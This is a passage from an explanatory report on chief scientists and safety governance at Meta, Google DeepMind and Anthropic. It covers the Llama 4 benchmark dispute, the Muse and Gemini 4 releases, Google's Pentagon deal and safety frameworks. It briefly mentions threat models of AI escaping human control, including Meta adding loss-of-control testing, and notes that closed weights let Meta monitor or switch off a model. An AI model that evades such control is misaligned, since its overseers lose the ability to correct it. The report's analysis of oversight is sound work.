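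LeCun therefore lost the language models to another part of the company more than two years before Wang arrived. He has said that he had almost nothing to do with them after the first Llama. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises an interview he gave the Financial Times as he was leaving. He complained that FAIR had many new ideas and "really cool stuff" that the product teams should have adopted, but that they chose what was safe and proven. He said a company that does this falls behind.

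LeCun is the only source for the claim that good ideas went to waste, and he named few of them. A product team with a deadline had sound reasons to be cautious, and LeCun was urging the company towards an approach he thought might take about a decade to mature. Either way, the split between laboratory and product group was a problem because it left nobody below the chief executive responsible for weighing the two.

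### The Llama 4 benchmark dispute

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but LMArena said the company should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena then changed its rules.

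LeCun told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This misleads readers even if every score is genuine, because someone who sees high scores for conversation and programming side by side will assume that one model can do both.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led the generative-AI group, had publicly denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained its models on the test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to software that still needed adjusting. His denial and LeCun's admission can both be correct. The LMArena episode supports LeCun's admission for one benchmark, but LeCun said he had little to do with the project, so he may have learned about the rest from colleagues.

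LeCun is also the main source for what happened next. He said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative-AI organisation. Zuckerberg has since given a milder version in the podcast interview that Witman covered, attributing the rebuilding to his unhappiness with Llama 4. Both men describe the same decision, but they differ on whether the cause was a weak model or a loss of trust, and LeCun is the only source for the loss of trust.

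### Alexandr Wang's arrival and LeCun's exit

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired Wang, its 28-year-old chief executive, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, now reported to Wang. FAIR continued as a group within the new organisation, and a smaller team called TBD Lab, which Wang ran directly, built the frontier models.

LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang learned fast and knew what he did not know, but had no experience of research or of what would attract or repel a researcher. "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," he added. He had founded FAIR on this principle, but it works much less well when a company wants hundreds of people and most of its chips working on a single model. He also suspected that colleagues, "including perhaps Alex", wanted him to stop telling the world that language models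 were a dead end.

Evidence of FAIR's decline also comes from sources other than LeCun. Several former employees told Fortune earlier in 2025 that the laboratory was "dying a slow death" as the company favoured commercial teams. In October The Information reported that Meta had begun to require an additional review of FAIR's papers before publication, and that LeCun had talked of stepping down as chief scientist partly for this reason. If that is right, he had lost the last of the freedoms on which he had built FAIR.

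Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility. This followed the advice in his April memo to Zuckerberg.

News of LeCun's plan to leave came out on 11 November 2025. He confirmed it eight days later in a cordial post, thanking Zuckerberg and other executives and saying that Meta would be a partner of his new company, AMI Labs. He was much harsher in the interview some weeks later, where he said that staying at Meta had become "politically difficult". By then he was seeking support for a company founded on the claim that Meta and its competitors had chosen the wrong technology. The parts of his account that only he can vouch for need to be read with that in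 mind, though it is no reason to dismiss the account.

### Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist under Wang

Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI for Meta in June 2025 and has been chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs since July. At OpenAI, he co-authored the original ChatGPT research and, as Wagner reported, was one of more than 20 "foundational researchers" on o1, the company's first reasoning model. His background was in large language models, the technology that LeCun rejected.

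Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months. Zuckerberg said Zhao had been the lab's "lead scientist from day one" and that the company was now making this formal. The Financial Times later reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that within days of joining Meta, Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and went as far as signing employment papers there, and that he received the title shortly afterwards. If Meta gave him the title partly to keep him, the announcement is weaker evidence of what he controls, though a researcher with another offer is also in a strong position to ask for real authority.

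The only public description of Zhao's powers is Zuckerberg's statement about the research agenda. Nobody has documented that he can allocate compute, appoint team leaders or hold back a release, and he reports to an executive who is not a scientist. When Zuckerberg recalled the decision to spend roughly "$100 billion or $200 billion", he remembered asking Wang whether it would work. Meta's finance chief also took her worries to Wang. Both stories come from a podcast on which Wang was a guest, so they naturally feature him, but they suggest that he answers for the research budget and that Zhao influences it through him.

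Wang has had to defend research against the product side as well. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Cox and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's team to use Instagram and Facebook data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang argued that Meta should first catch up with OpenAI and Google. A chief AI officer with Zuckerberg's backing could win such an argument more easily than LeCun, who had reported to Cox.

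### Dawn Song's short-lived team

In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as a vice-president of AI research. Headlines called her Meta's research chief, which overstated the job. Song said she was joining to help shape the company's work on AI safety and security (Chow, 2026, *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). She brought many staff from Virtue AI, a start-up she had co-founded, which tested AI agents for weaknesses and built safeguards for them.

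She made her remarks about agents being the next frontier just before she joined Meta, so they reflect her own interests more than the company's plans. Her Berkeley centre had recently introduced Agents' Last Exam, a test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 industries. According to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report on the appointment, she reported to Nat Friedman, another of the lab's senior executives. Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, reported to Wang and so apparently had no direct authority over her safety work.

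The arrangement lasted a little over three months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up. A spokesman, Andy Stone, attributed the dismissals to clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026), a Korean account of the dismissals, lists Song among the three Virtue AI founders who had joined in June, so her appointment has probably ended too.

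### The Muse models

The rebuilt organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute, thanks to changes in its design, training method and choice of data. Meta called it the first step on a "scaling ladder", its name for the usual practice of testing methods on smaller models first. This suggests that Zhao and his colleagues brought over a practice that Meta had lacked or had followed less strictly.

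A personal assistant app, also called Muse, came out in the United States on 8 September, and people downloaded it 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the lab's first model that Meta calls frontier-class. The company trained it at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and reported leading results on tests of personal and professional agents, memory and coding.

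The abilities Meta advertises show how closely its research now follows the product. "Active Memory" carries facts about a user from one conversation to another, and "Active Focus" keeps the model working on a long task when its first approach fails. An assistant needs both, but they are also real research problems. The first is close to the continual learning that Tworek wanted to study at OpenAI, so research with a product goal is not necessarily trivial. However, the goal affects which version of a problem gets attention, and a method such as V-JEPA, which has no obvious place in the app, has to compete with work that does.

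Meta has clearly recovered from Llama 4. It is uncertain how much the new structure contributed, because the company changed its leaders, researchers and computing power at the same time. Capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025 and then nearly doubled. A looser organisation with the same money might also have produced a good model, although Meta also had plenty of money when it made Llama 4.

Relying on a small number of exceptional people also carries the risk that they will leave. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid researchers in the industry, left TBD Lab in September 2026 after delaying his departure until the Muse launch, according to Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. But Denny Zhou, who founded the reasoning team for Google's Gemini models, reportedly joined the lab earlier that year.

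### From open weights to paid access

LeCun was the best-known defender of releasing a model's weights, or parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. He argued that people will eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, and that a handful of companies should not control them all. Zuckerberg also made a commercial case. Meta did not sell access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it would gain if outside developers improved them.

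| Model | Released | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Weights for researchers who applied |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Weights for almost anyone, including most businesses |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Weights for almost anyone, with some restrictions |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Meta's own products and a private preview for developers |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Meta's products and an interface for outside developers |
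| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Developer interface and the coding product Muse Code |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Muse Code subscribers |

The newsletter article *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. Albergotti described the Muse models announced in September as open source. That does not match the terms for Spark or Wonder, though Meta may have released other Muse models more freely.

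LeCun's departure did not cause this change. In July 2025, while LeCun was still chief scientist of FAIR, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as its systems approached superintelligence. Meta also now sells access to Muse to subscribers and developers, so free weights would undercut its own product. LeCun's years of advocacy had helped make openness part of Meta's reputation, but he never had the power to decide on a release, and the policy lasted as long as Zuckerberg thought it was useful.

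### Safety policy before and after LeCun

LeCun considered talk of AI wiping out humanity absurd. In May 2024, Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote of the urgent need to learn to control systems much smarter than people. LeCun replied that researchers first needed some hint of "a design for a system smarter than a house cat" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy*, 2025). He thought safety mattered, but that nobody could make an unknown machine safe in advance, just as engineers could not have made jet engines reliable before inventing them.

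He also believed his own design would be easier to control. A system that plans with a world model chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and its designers could add safety rules to that cost so that the system would reject any plan it expected to hurt someone. A language model has no such place for a rule, and training can only make bad behaviour less likely. The proposal is attractive for simple prohibitions, but someone still has to define harm in terms the system can calculate, and the system has to predict that harm correctly. These are two of the central problems of alignment.

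Meta adopted a safety framework while LeCun was there, despite his views. The company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and cited them in its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025. Meta promised not to release a model that would substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and to stop development in the most serious cases. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, welcomed the admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but objected that the framework covered only misuse by people when experts expected AI agents to become common.

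That omission matches LeCun's opinions, since he did not believe existing AI could escape human control. But there is no evidence that he wrote or influenced the framework, and many of his colleagues may have thought the same.

Version 2, set out in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control to the catastrophic risks the company tests for. Meta also began publishing Safety & Preparedness Reports with the evidence behind its release decisions. In the first, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that the remaining risk of using the model in its assistant was acceptable. Meta tested for the same three kinds of risk again when it opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers, who could connect the model to their own tools.

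On paper, Meta's safety policy became broader after LeCun left, but his absence explains little of the change. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report on their new frontier models, and agents had become far more capable in the meantime. Under both versions of the policy, Meta judges its own models, and Zuckerberg has argued that developers should decide for themselves how fast to proceed.

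The policy also depends on people to carry it out. Stone said Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk after the Virtue AI dismissals, and the company may have other specialists for the work. But it had recruited the Virtue AI team specifically to make its agents safer, and dismissed it ten days before releasing a model whose main selling point is its skill as an agent.

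Closing the weights probably did more than either framework to change what Meta can do about a dangerous model. Meta could not recall Llama once people had downloaded it, and anyone could remove the safeguards with a little further training. Because Muse's weights are closed, Meta can monitor it, correct it or switch it off. But outside safety researchers, who used Llama's weights to study how a modern language model works inside, can examine Muse only through its answers.

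## Google, where the chief scientist's post moved away from daily control

Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist in April 2023, when the company merged its two AI laboratories. Dean had co-founded one of them, Google Brain, in California. Demis Hassabis ran the other, DeepMind, a London company that he had co-founded and Google had bought in 2014. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Dean gave up running Google's research division and, unlike LeCun after he gave up running FAIR, went on to help lead development of the company's main model.

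### Dean's part in Gemini

Before the merger, Google was funding two competing efforts to build a large language model. Researchers in California had built PaLM, and DeepMind had built Chinchilla. Dean later recalled writing a one-page memo in which he criticised this arrangement for splitting Google's chips, best people and best ideas. He wanted a single team to train one model that could handle text, images and sound from the start, which led to Gemini.

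Two teams with 1,000 chips each can train two medium-sized models, but they will repeat many of each other's experiments. If they combine into one team with 2,000 chips, they can train a larger model and run each experiment once. But a bad decision then affects the whole effort, and more senior people have to agree on each decision.

Dean and DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals were Gemini's original technical co-leads, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters account that draws on seven people familiar with the project (Cai, 2026). Dean so had a large say in how Google built the model. Senior researchers of his rank also protected other work. Three of Cai's sources said staff under some of the leaders who left in August 2026 had been unusually free to do research that did not directly serve Gemini.

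The merger did not give the new unit control of Google's AI products. Peers argued in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw* that this had held Google back in competing with OpenAI. Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind in October 2024. The teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to build on the models, followed in January 2025, according to 凤凰网's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), a Chinese history of the unit. Before the January move, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had disagreed over how quickly to develop product features.

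Meta had dealt with the same problem by moving its language models from the laboratory to a product group. Google instead brought the product groups into the laboratory, so one organisation could weigh research against product work. But this also made Google DeepMind much more important to the parent company's business, which gave Pichai more reason to care who ran it.

### The letters of August 2026

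Pichai and Hassabis announced the reorganisation on 5 August 2026. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to concentrate on the arrival of AGI, which he believed was close. He became Alphabet's chief scientist and chair of Google DeepMind, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis give AGI his full attention.

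Koray Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind 13 years earlier and started its deep-learning team. As the unit's new head, he runs the Gemini app and developer teams as well as the research. He remains Google's chief AI architect, a post Pichai gave him in 2025 to get Gemini into the company's other products. He wrote in his own memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, that the unit had to "operate with absolute intention and velocity".

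The same day, Dean announced that he was leaving after 27 years, along with Vinyals and two other senior researchers, to start Discovery Loop, a company that Google is backing. A Google spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of job were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

The title of chair gives Hassabis no obvious power over Kavukcuoglu. A chair normally leads the board that appoints and oversees a chief executive, but Google DeepMind is a unit inside Google, and Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at the unit.

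### Promotion, power shift or formality

Google presented the change as a promotion to work on long-term strategy. Many staff in London thought Google was moving power to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. The Information wrote that the change "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the unit day to day.

Several people inside the unit described the change anonymously in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), which also includes Google's replies.

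| Question | What the staff said | What Google said |
|---|---|---|
| Is power moving to Mountain View? | Yes, and reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time | No, and Hassabis and much of the leadership will stay in London |
| Is the unit losing its independence? | Yes, partly because it no longer has its own chief executive | It keeps separate leadership and autonomy over research |
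| Was Hassabis absent from Gemini? | One engineer had never seen him walk around the office in the Gemini area | He works across both time zones and visits Mountain View regularly |

Google's statements about where its leaders work don't establish who makes decisions, since Hassabis can remain in London while decisions about Gemini are made in California. Kavukcuoglu moved to California in 2025. *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, a Chinese article by 鲍 that draws on the Financial Times, reports that he sits beside Google co-founder Sergey Brin. A source with direct knowledge told Cai that some London leaders lost influence over Gemini's technical direction after Kavukcuoglu moved and Hassabis reduced his involvement.

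The evidence that Kavukcuoglu was already in charge is strong. Five of Cai's sources said he had overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began in 2023. In an earlier profile based on interviews with nine current and former employees, The Information called Kavukcuoglu the "indispensable fixer" for Google's models. Hassabis himself wrote in his letter that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

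The London staff were also largely right. Power over Gemini had been moving to California for at least a year, and the letters made this official. Other changes were new. Google did not appoint another chief executive for the unit, Dean and Vinyals left, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff the next day that several non-technical teams would move into Google's corporate structure. These changes make the unit more like an ordinary division of Google.

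It is harder to tell whether Hassabis wanted to go. He had been spending much of his time outside the company and has always been more interested in science than products, so the new job may suit him. But 鲍 relays a report that senior executives had grown frustrated with his lack of attention to commercial needs. One complaint was that he had offered free access to AlphaFold, the system for predicting protein shapes that won him a share of a Nobel prize. Someone close to Google denied any tension and pointed out that Hassabis had led the launch of Gemini. It could also be that Hassabis wanted to give up duties that his superiors wanted to take away.

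Brin, a co-founder with a large share of Alphabet's votes, also influences what the unit works on, though he has no executive title. One of Cai's sources said he had used his position to push resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement. In April 2026 he told hundreds of employees that the unit had to move faster. He reportedly backed Kavukcuoglu. A chief scientist at Google therefore had to work with a founder who could redirect research without holding a research post.

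### Why Google fell behind on coding

Google briefly had the world's leading model in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3. By the following summer it was well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, especially in coding. One engineer told Nolan that the mistake dated from summer 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating ChatGPT as a chatbot. Meanwhile, competitors were working on models that could write software and act as agents.

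Those abilities are useful for much more than programming. An agent that can write and run a program can also sort thousands of files, check accounts or turn a folder of notes into a report, even if the person using it never sees any code. Anthropic built Cowork, an assistant for office work, on the technology behind its programming tool, Claude Code. A lab with good coding models can also use them to speed up its own research, as Pachocki described at OpenAI, so Google risked falling further behind by waiting.

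The choice was reasonable at the time, because search paid for Google's research and ChatGPT threatened search. The Gemini app more than doubled its monthly users in a year, to over 950 million. Google succeeded at what it prioritised but underestimated something else. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said, adding that catching up then became political.

Two of Cai's sources also blamed a shortage of compute, and said disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders left coding with fewer resources. Dean's plan had brought the company's chips and researchers together, but apparently nobody below Pichai could reliably settle disputes over how to use them. Google Cloud also wanted the chips, Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), to serve its customers.

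Outsiders tended to link the problem to Hassabis. Axios quoted Dan Shipper, who runs a software company, as saying that Hassabis cared more about research directions such as world models than about coding. The timing does not fit this explanation very well, because Kavukcuoglu was already overseeing model development during most or all of the period in which engineers say Google neglected coding. The August reorganisation therefore gave more power to the executive who had been closest to the mistake. The best argument for this is that he had been responsible for the models without having enough authority over the other leaders or the supply of chips.

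Google showed its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased when Hassabis stepped aside. Two people told Cai that internal tests had shown it trailing competitors in areas such as coding. Google seems to have held the model back mostly because it was not good enough, though some company sources told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and agents and said its teams were working on it.

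Two of the company's best-known researchers left within a week of each other in June. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini and co-inventor of the Transformer, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, as did two other AlphaFold researchers. Employees gave Nolan several reasons for such exits: some people were frustrated at being behind, competitors were offering a lot of money, and shares in a company that had not yet gone public might make them rich.

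These departures, particularly Shazeer's, probably made the delay worse, but they cannot have started it. By June, coding had been a low priority for about a year, and Google had already promised a release for that month. Falling behind more likely encouraged people to leave, which made it harder to catch up.

### The recovery with Gemini 4

Some outsiders thought the unit would not recover. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* said that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, blaming poor compute allocation and the departure of many people from its reinforcement-learning teams. The following month, Kavukcuoglu said that Gemini 4 was almost ready, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*.

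Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as the company's strongest model and emphasised its skill at cybersecurity and long tasks. Gemini 4 Neon, Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, followed on 18 November. It scored 61 on a general index of ability and ranked third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

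The improvement in coding was greater than that ranking suggests. On a separate test of coding agents, Neon scored 59, while Fable 5.2 and another leading Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, each scored 58. A one-point lead means little, especially as each company's model ran in its own coding software. But Neon cost $6.86 per task, against $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable. Google caught up on this measure within a few months of engineers complaining that it was far behind, and SemiAnalysis's verdict now looks wrong.

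Kavukcuoglu deserves some credit for the recovery, since he was overseeing the models, but the reorganisation probably contributed little to it. Google had said before August that it was training Gemini 4, and Hassabis praised the model's progress in his farewell letter. The work that led to the recovery therefore began while Hassabis was still chief executive and Dean still chief scientist. The new structure may have helped with the quick succession of releases, which depended more on decisions made after August.

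Kavukcuoglu's appointment may also help with the next dispute over chips. Senior people in Google Cloud expected it to ease their quarrels with DeepMind, Cai reported. His second job, as chief AI architect, lets him coordinate the chip, cloud and product teams and helps settle their competition for TPUs, according to a late-November Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网. A research leader who is also responsible for products can decide faster how to divide chips between the two. Exploratory projects may lose out if nobody of similar rank speaks for them, and Google did not immediately explain what would happen to the projects that Dean and the other departing leaders had protected.

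### From a weapons ban to the Pentagon agreement

When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 Google dropped Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. It then published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The same year Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to do so.

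On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. It would instead judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed the likely harm. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that nothing had changed about the principles and that Google needed to work with democratic governments. The argument for working with governments is serious, because a democracy that refuses to use AI for defence may be at a disadvantage against one-party states that do. But Hassabis was plainly wrong that the principles had not changed, since Google had replaced outright prohibitions with case-by-case judgment.

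A year later the Pentagon asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

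In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google had accepted it could not veto particular uses, and that the contract's language on what the military should not do was not binding. The limit to lawful uses is weaker than it sounds, because legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could analyse millions of people's records cheaply. On a classified network, Google may also never learn how the military uses the model, so it cannot weigh benefits against harms in the way its new principles require.

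About 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that at least 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed it openly. London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Google's internal review still stops some projects, and Turner credits it with the company's decision to withdraw from bidding for a drone contract.

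### What Alex Turner hoped Dean could do

Turner had spent the previous months trying to prevent the agreement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he first considered organising a large protest, but decided that Google could easily replace 100 ordinary research engineers but not a few stars. He thought Dean alone might be enough, because Dean was revered inside the company, helped to lead Gemini and had publicly condemned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

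In February he wrote to Dean about another set of government contracts, with agencies involved in immigration enforcement. Dean suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian. None of them replied. Dean's advice was a fair indication that those three made decisions about contracts and that he, as Google's chief scientist, did not.

Turner then organised a petition asking Dean to fight the Pentagon's terms, and about 250 people in Google's AI research teams signed it within a day or two. At Turner's request, Dean also signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the participation of Google employees had added to some officials' worries that Google might later back out of an agreement.

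Before a lunch with Dean on 17 March, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for restrictions that Google could offer the Pentagon. Under the proposal, the chief scientist would be the "single root of trust" and would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud. The body would advise Pichai in private and could delay a contract by up to 10 days. Pichai could overrule it, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would disclose that he had done so. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give notice and reveal which of its findings remained unresolved.

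The proposal would have given a chief scientist influence over what happened to a model after researchers had finished it, which Dean lacked. It relied on publicity inside the company instead of a veto, which made it easier for Google to accept but also easier to ignore. It also depended on one person, and Dean left less than five months after the lunch. The nearest equivalent post, chief scientist of Alphabet, went to Hassabis, who had helped remove the weapons ban. Turner had anticipated part of this problem by making the body hard to close once its members were in place.

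Dean did not take up the suggestion to lead the body, and Turner has not disclosed the rest of their conversation. In April, Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. They passed it to their subordinates and never gave Turner an assessment. Google signed a few weeks later. Turner learned of it from a group chat late at night and left the company on 9 June.

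Turner believes Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to resign. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he guesses that Dean made no such threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. That inference is weak, because Pichai might have rejected a threat. People inside Google told The Information that Dean had become less central to Gemini by then, and Google released a competitive flagship little more than three months after Dean left. But Pichai could not have known in April that this release would follow, and with Gemini already under pressure, he might have made concessions to avoid the risk of losing Dean.

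When Dean left, Turner updated his essay to praise him for honouring the 2018 pledge, but noted that no public information connected the departure to the Pentagon. Dean gave The New York Times a more general reason, saying that outside a public company he and his colleagues could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

Hassabis once tried to give DeepMind a separate legal structure with a partly independent board, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then concluded that the better way to influence Google was to build trust and keep a place among the decision-makers, so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up. Turner replies that this approach produced no binding limits in the most important case so far. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though outsiders can't check this. Hassabis probably has less influence now than he had in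 April, because he now advises the people who make the decisions.

### Who oversees safety at Google DeepMind

Neither August letter mentioned safety research or named anyone to lead it. In 2025 Anca Dragan headed the unit's work on AI safety and alignment, and Rohin Shah led its research on the safety of AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, led an internal council on the most extreme risks. It is unclear whether all three kept these roles after the reorganisation. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of frontier research, so he presumably oversees technical safety research too.

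Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024, describes levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm, for example by assisting a major cyberattack. If tests show that a model is approaching one of these levels, Google has to prepare a plan to deal with the danger, and internal councils review it. The 2025 version listed Legg's council among them but gave Dean, the company's chief scientist, no separate vote. Like OpenAI's chief scientist, he could therefore influence a decision about a dangerous model but had no power to stop its release. It is unclear whether Google has revised the framework since August.

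In early September, Google moved its AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team was not necessarily the group that does technical alignment research, although the headline calls it a safety team.

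The move reversed an earlier policy. In April 2024 Google had transferred its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it builds its models. Reviewers outside the unit may find it easier to object to a release, because they no longer report to the executive whose schedule they would delay. But the global affairs organisation has its own interests, including good relations with governments that buy Google's technology. The team will also need to see new models early enough to influence them, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists the loss of that access among the concerns about the move.

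## Jared Kaplan at Anthropic, a science chief with safety duties

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, also became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. Neither Pachocki at OpenAI nor Dean at Google had such authority.

### From theoretical physics to scaling laws

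Kaplan earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Harvard, became a professor at Johns Hopkins University and began advising OpenAI in 2019. In January 2020 he, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and seven colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many language models with different amounts of compute, data and parameters, and measured each model's loss, a measure of prediction error that Pachocki later proposed for safety limits.

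Loss fell smoothly as compute increased. With a sensible choice of model size and data, ten times as much compute multiplied the loss by about 10^−0.05, or 0.89, whether the starting amount of compute was small or large. A formula like this, which predicts a model's performance from the resources that go into it, is called a scaling law.

Suppose a lab has to choose between two training methods. Method A improves at the 2020 rate, with an exponent of 0.05. Method B does worse at first but improves slightly faster, with an exponent of 0.06. The lab can test both with up to 100 units of compute, so the last row is a forecast.

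| Units of compute | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 2.12 | 2.05 |

A lab that stopped at 10 units would wrongly pick method A. Using the trend across all three tests, it would pick B and could also predict the result of the expensive run. If that run only got the loss down to 2.20, the engineers would have good reason to look for a fault. Sutskever had argued for bigger experiments in 2017 largely from conviction, but by 2020 a research chief could show a forecast to the people paying for the chips.

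The forecast covers a model's average prediction error but not which abilities it will gain. The 2020 paper also got an important recommendation wrong. It advised a lab with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 the DeepMind researchers who built Chinchilla found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. GPT-3, which Kaplan had worked on, was too large for the amount of text OpenAI trained it on. Because every lab uses scaling laws for planning, a mistake in them can spread widely.

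Kaplan left with Amodei and others to found Anthropic in 2021. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), he told the US Senate that AI might start to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution within a decade. Scaling also shaped Anthropic's safety rules. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for full tests after each fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At the 2020 rate, a fourfold increase lowers loss by about 7%.

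### The officer's duties

Anthropic created the officer's post with the first version of the policy in September 2023. McCandlish, another co-founder with a senior technical job, held it for a year before Kaplan took over, a change covered in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds*. At the handover, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

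Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the officer six duties. He proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and reviews major contracts for compliance. He also makes sure the policy has enough resources, handles reports of possible breaches, and interprets unclear rules.

The policy does not name the officer. Kaplan is the last person known to have taken the post, so he probably still holds it, though this is unconfirmed. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current.

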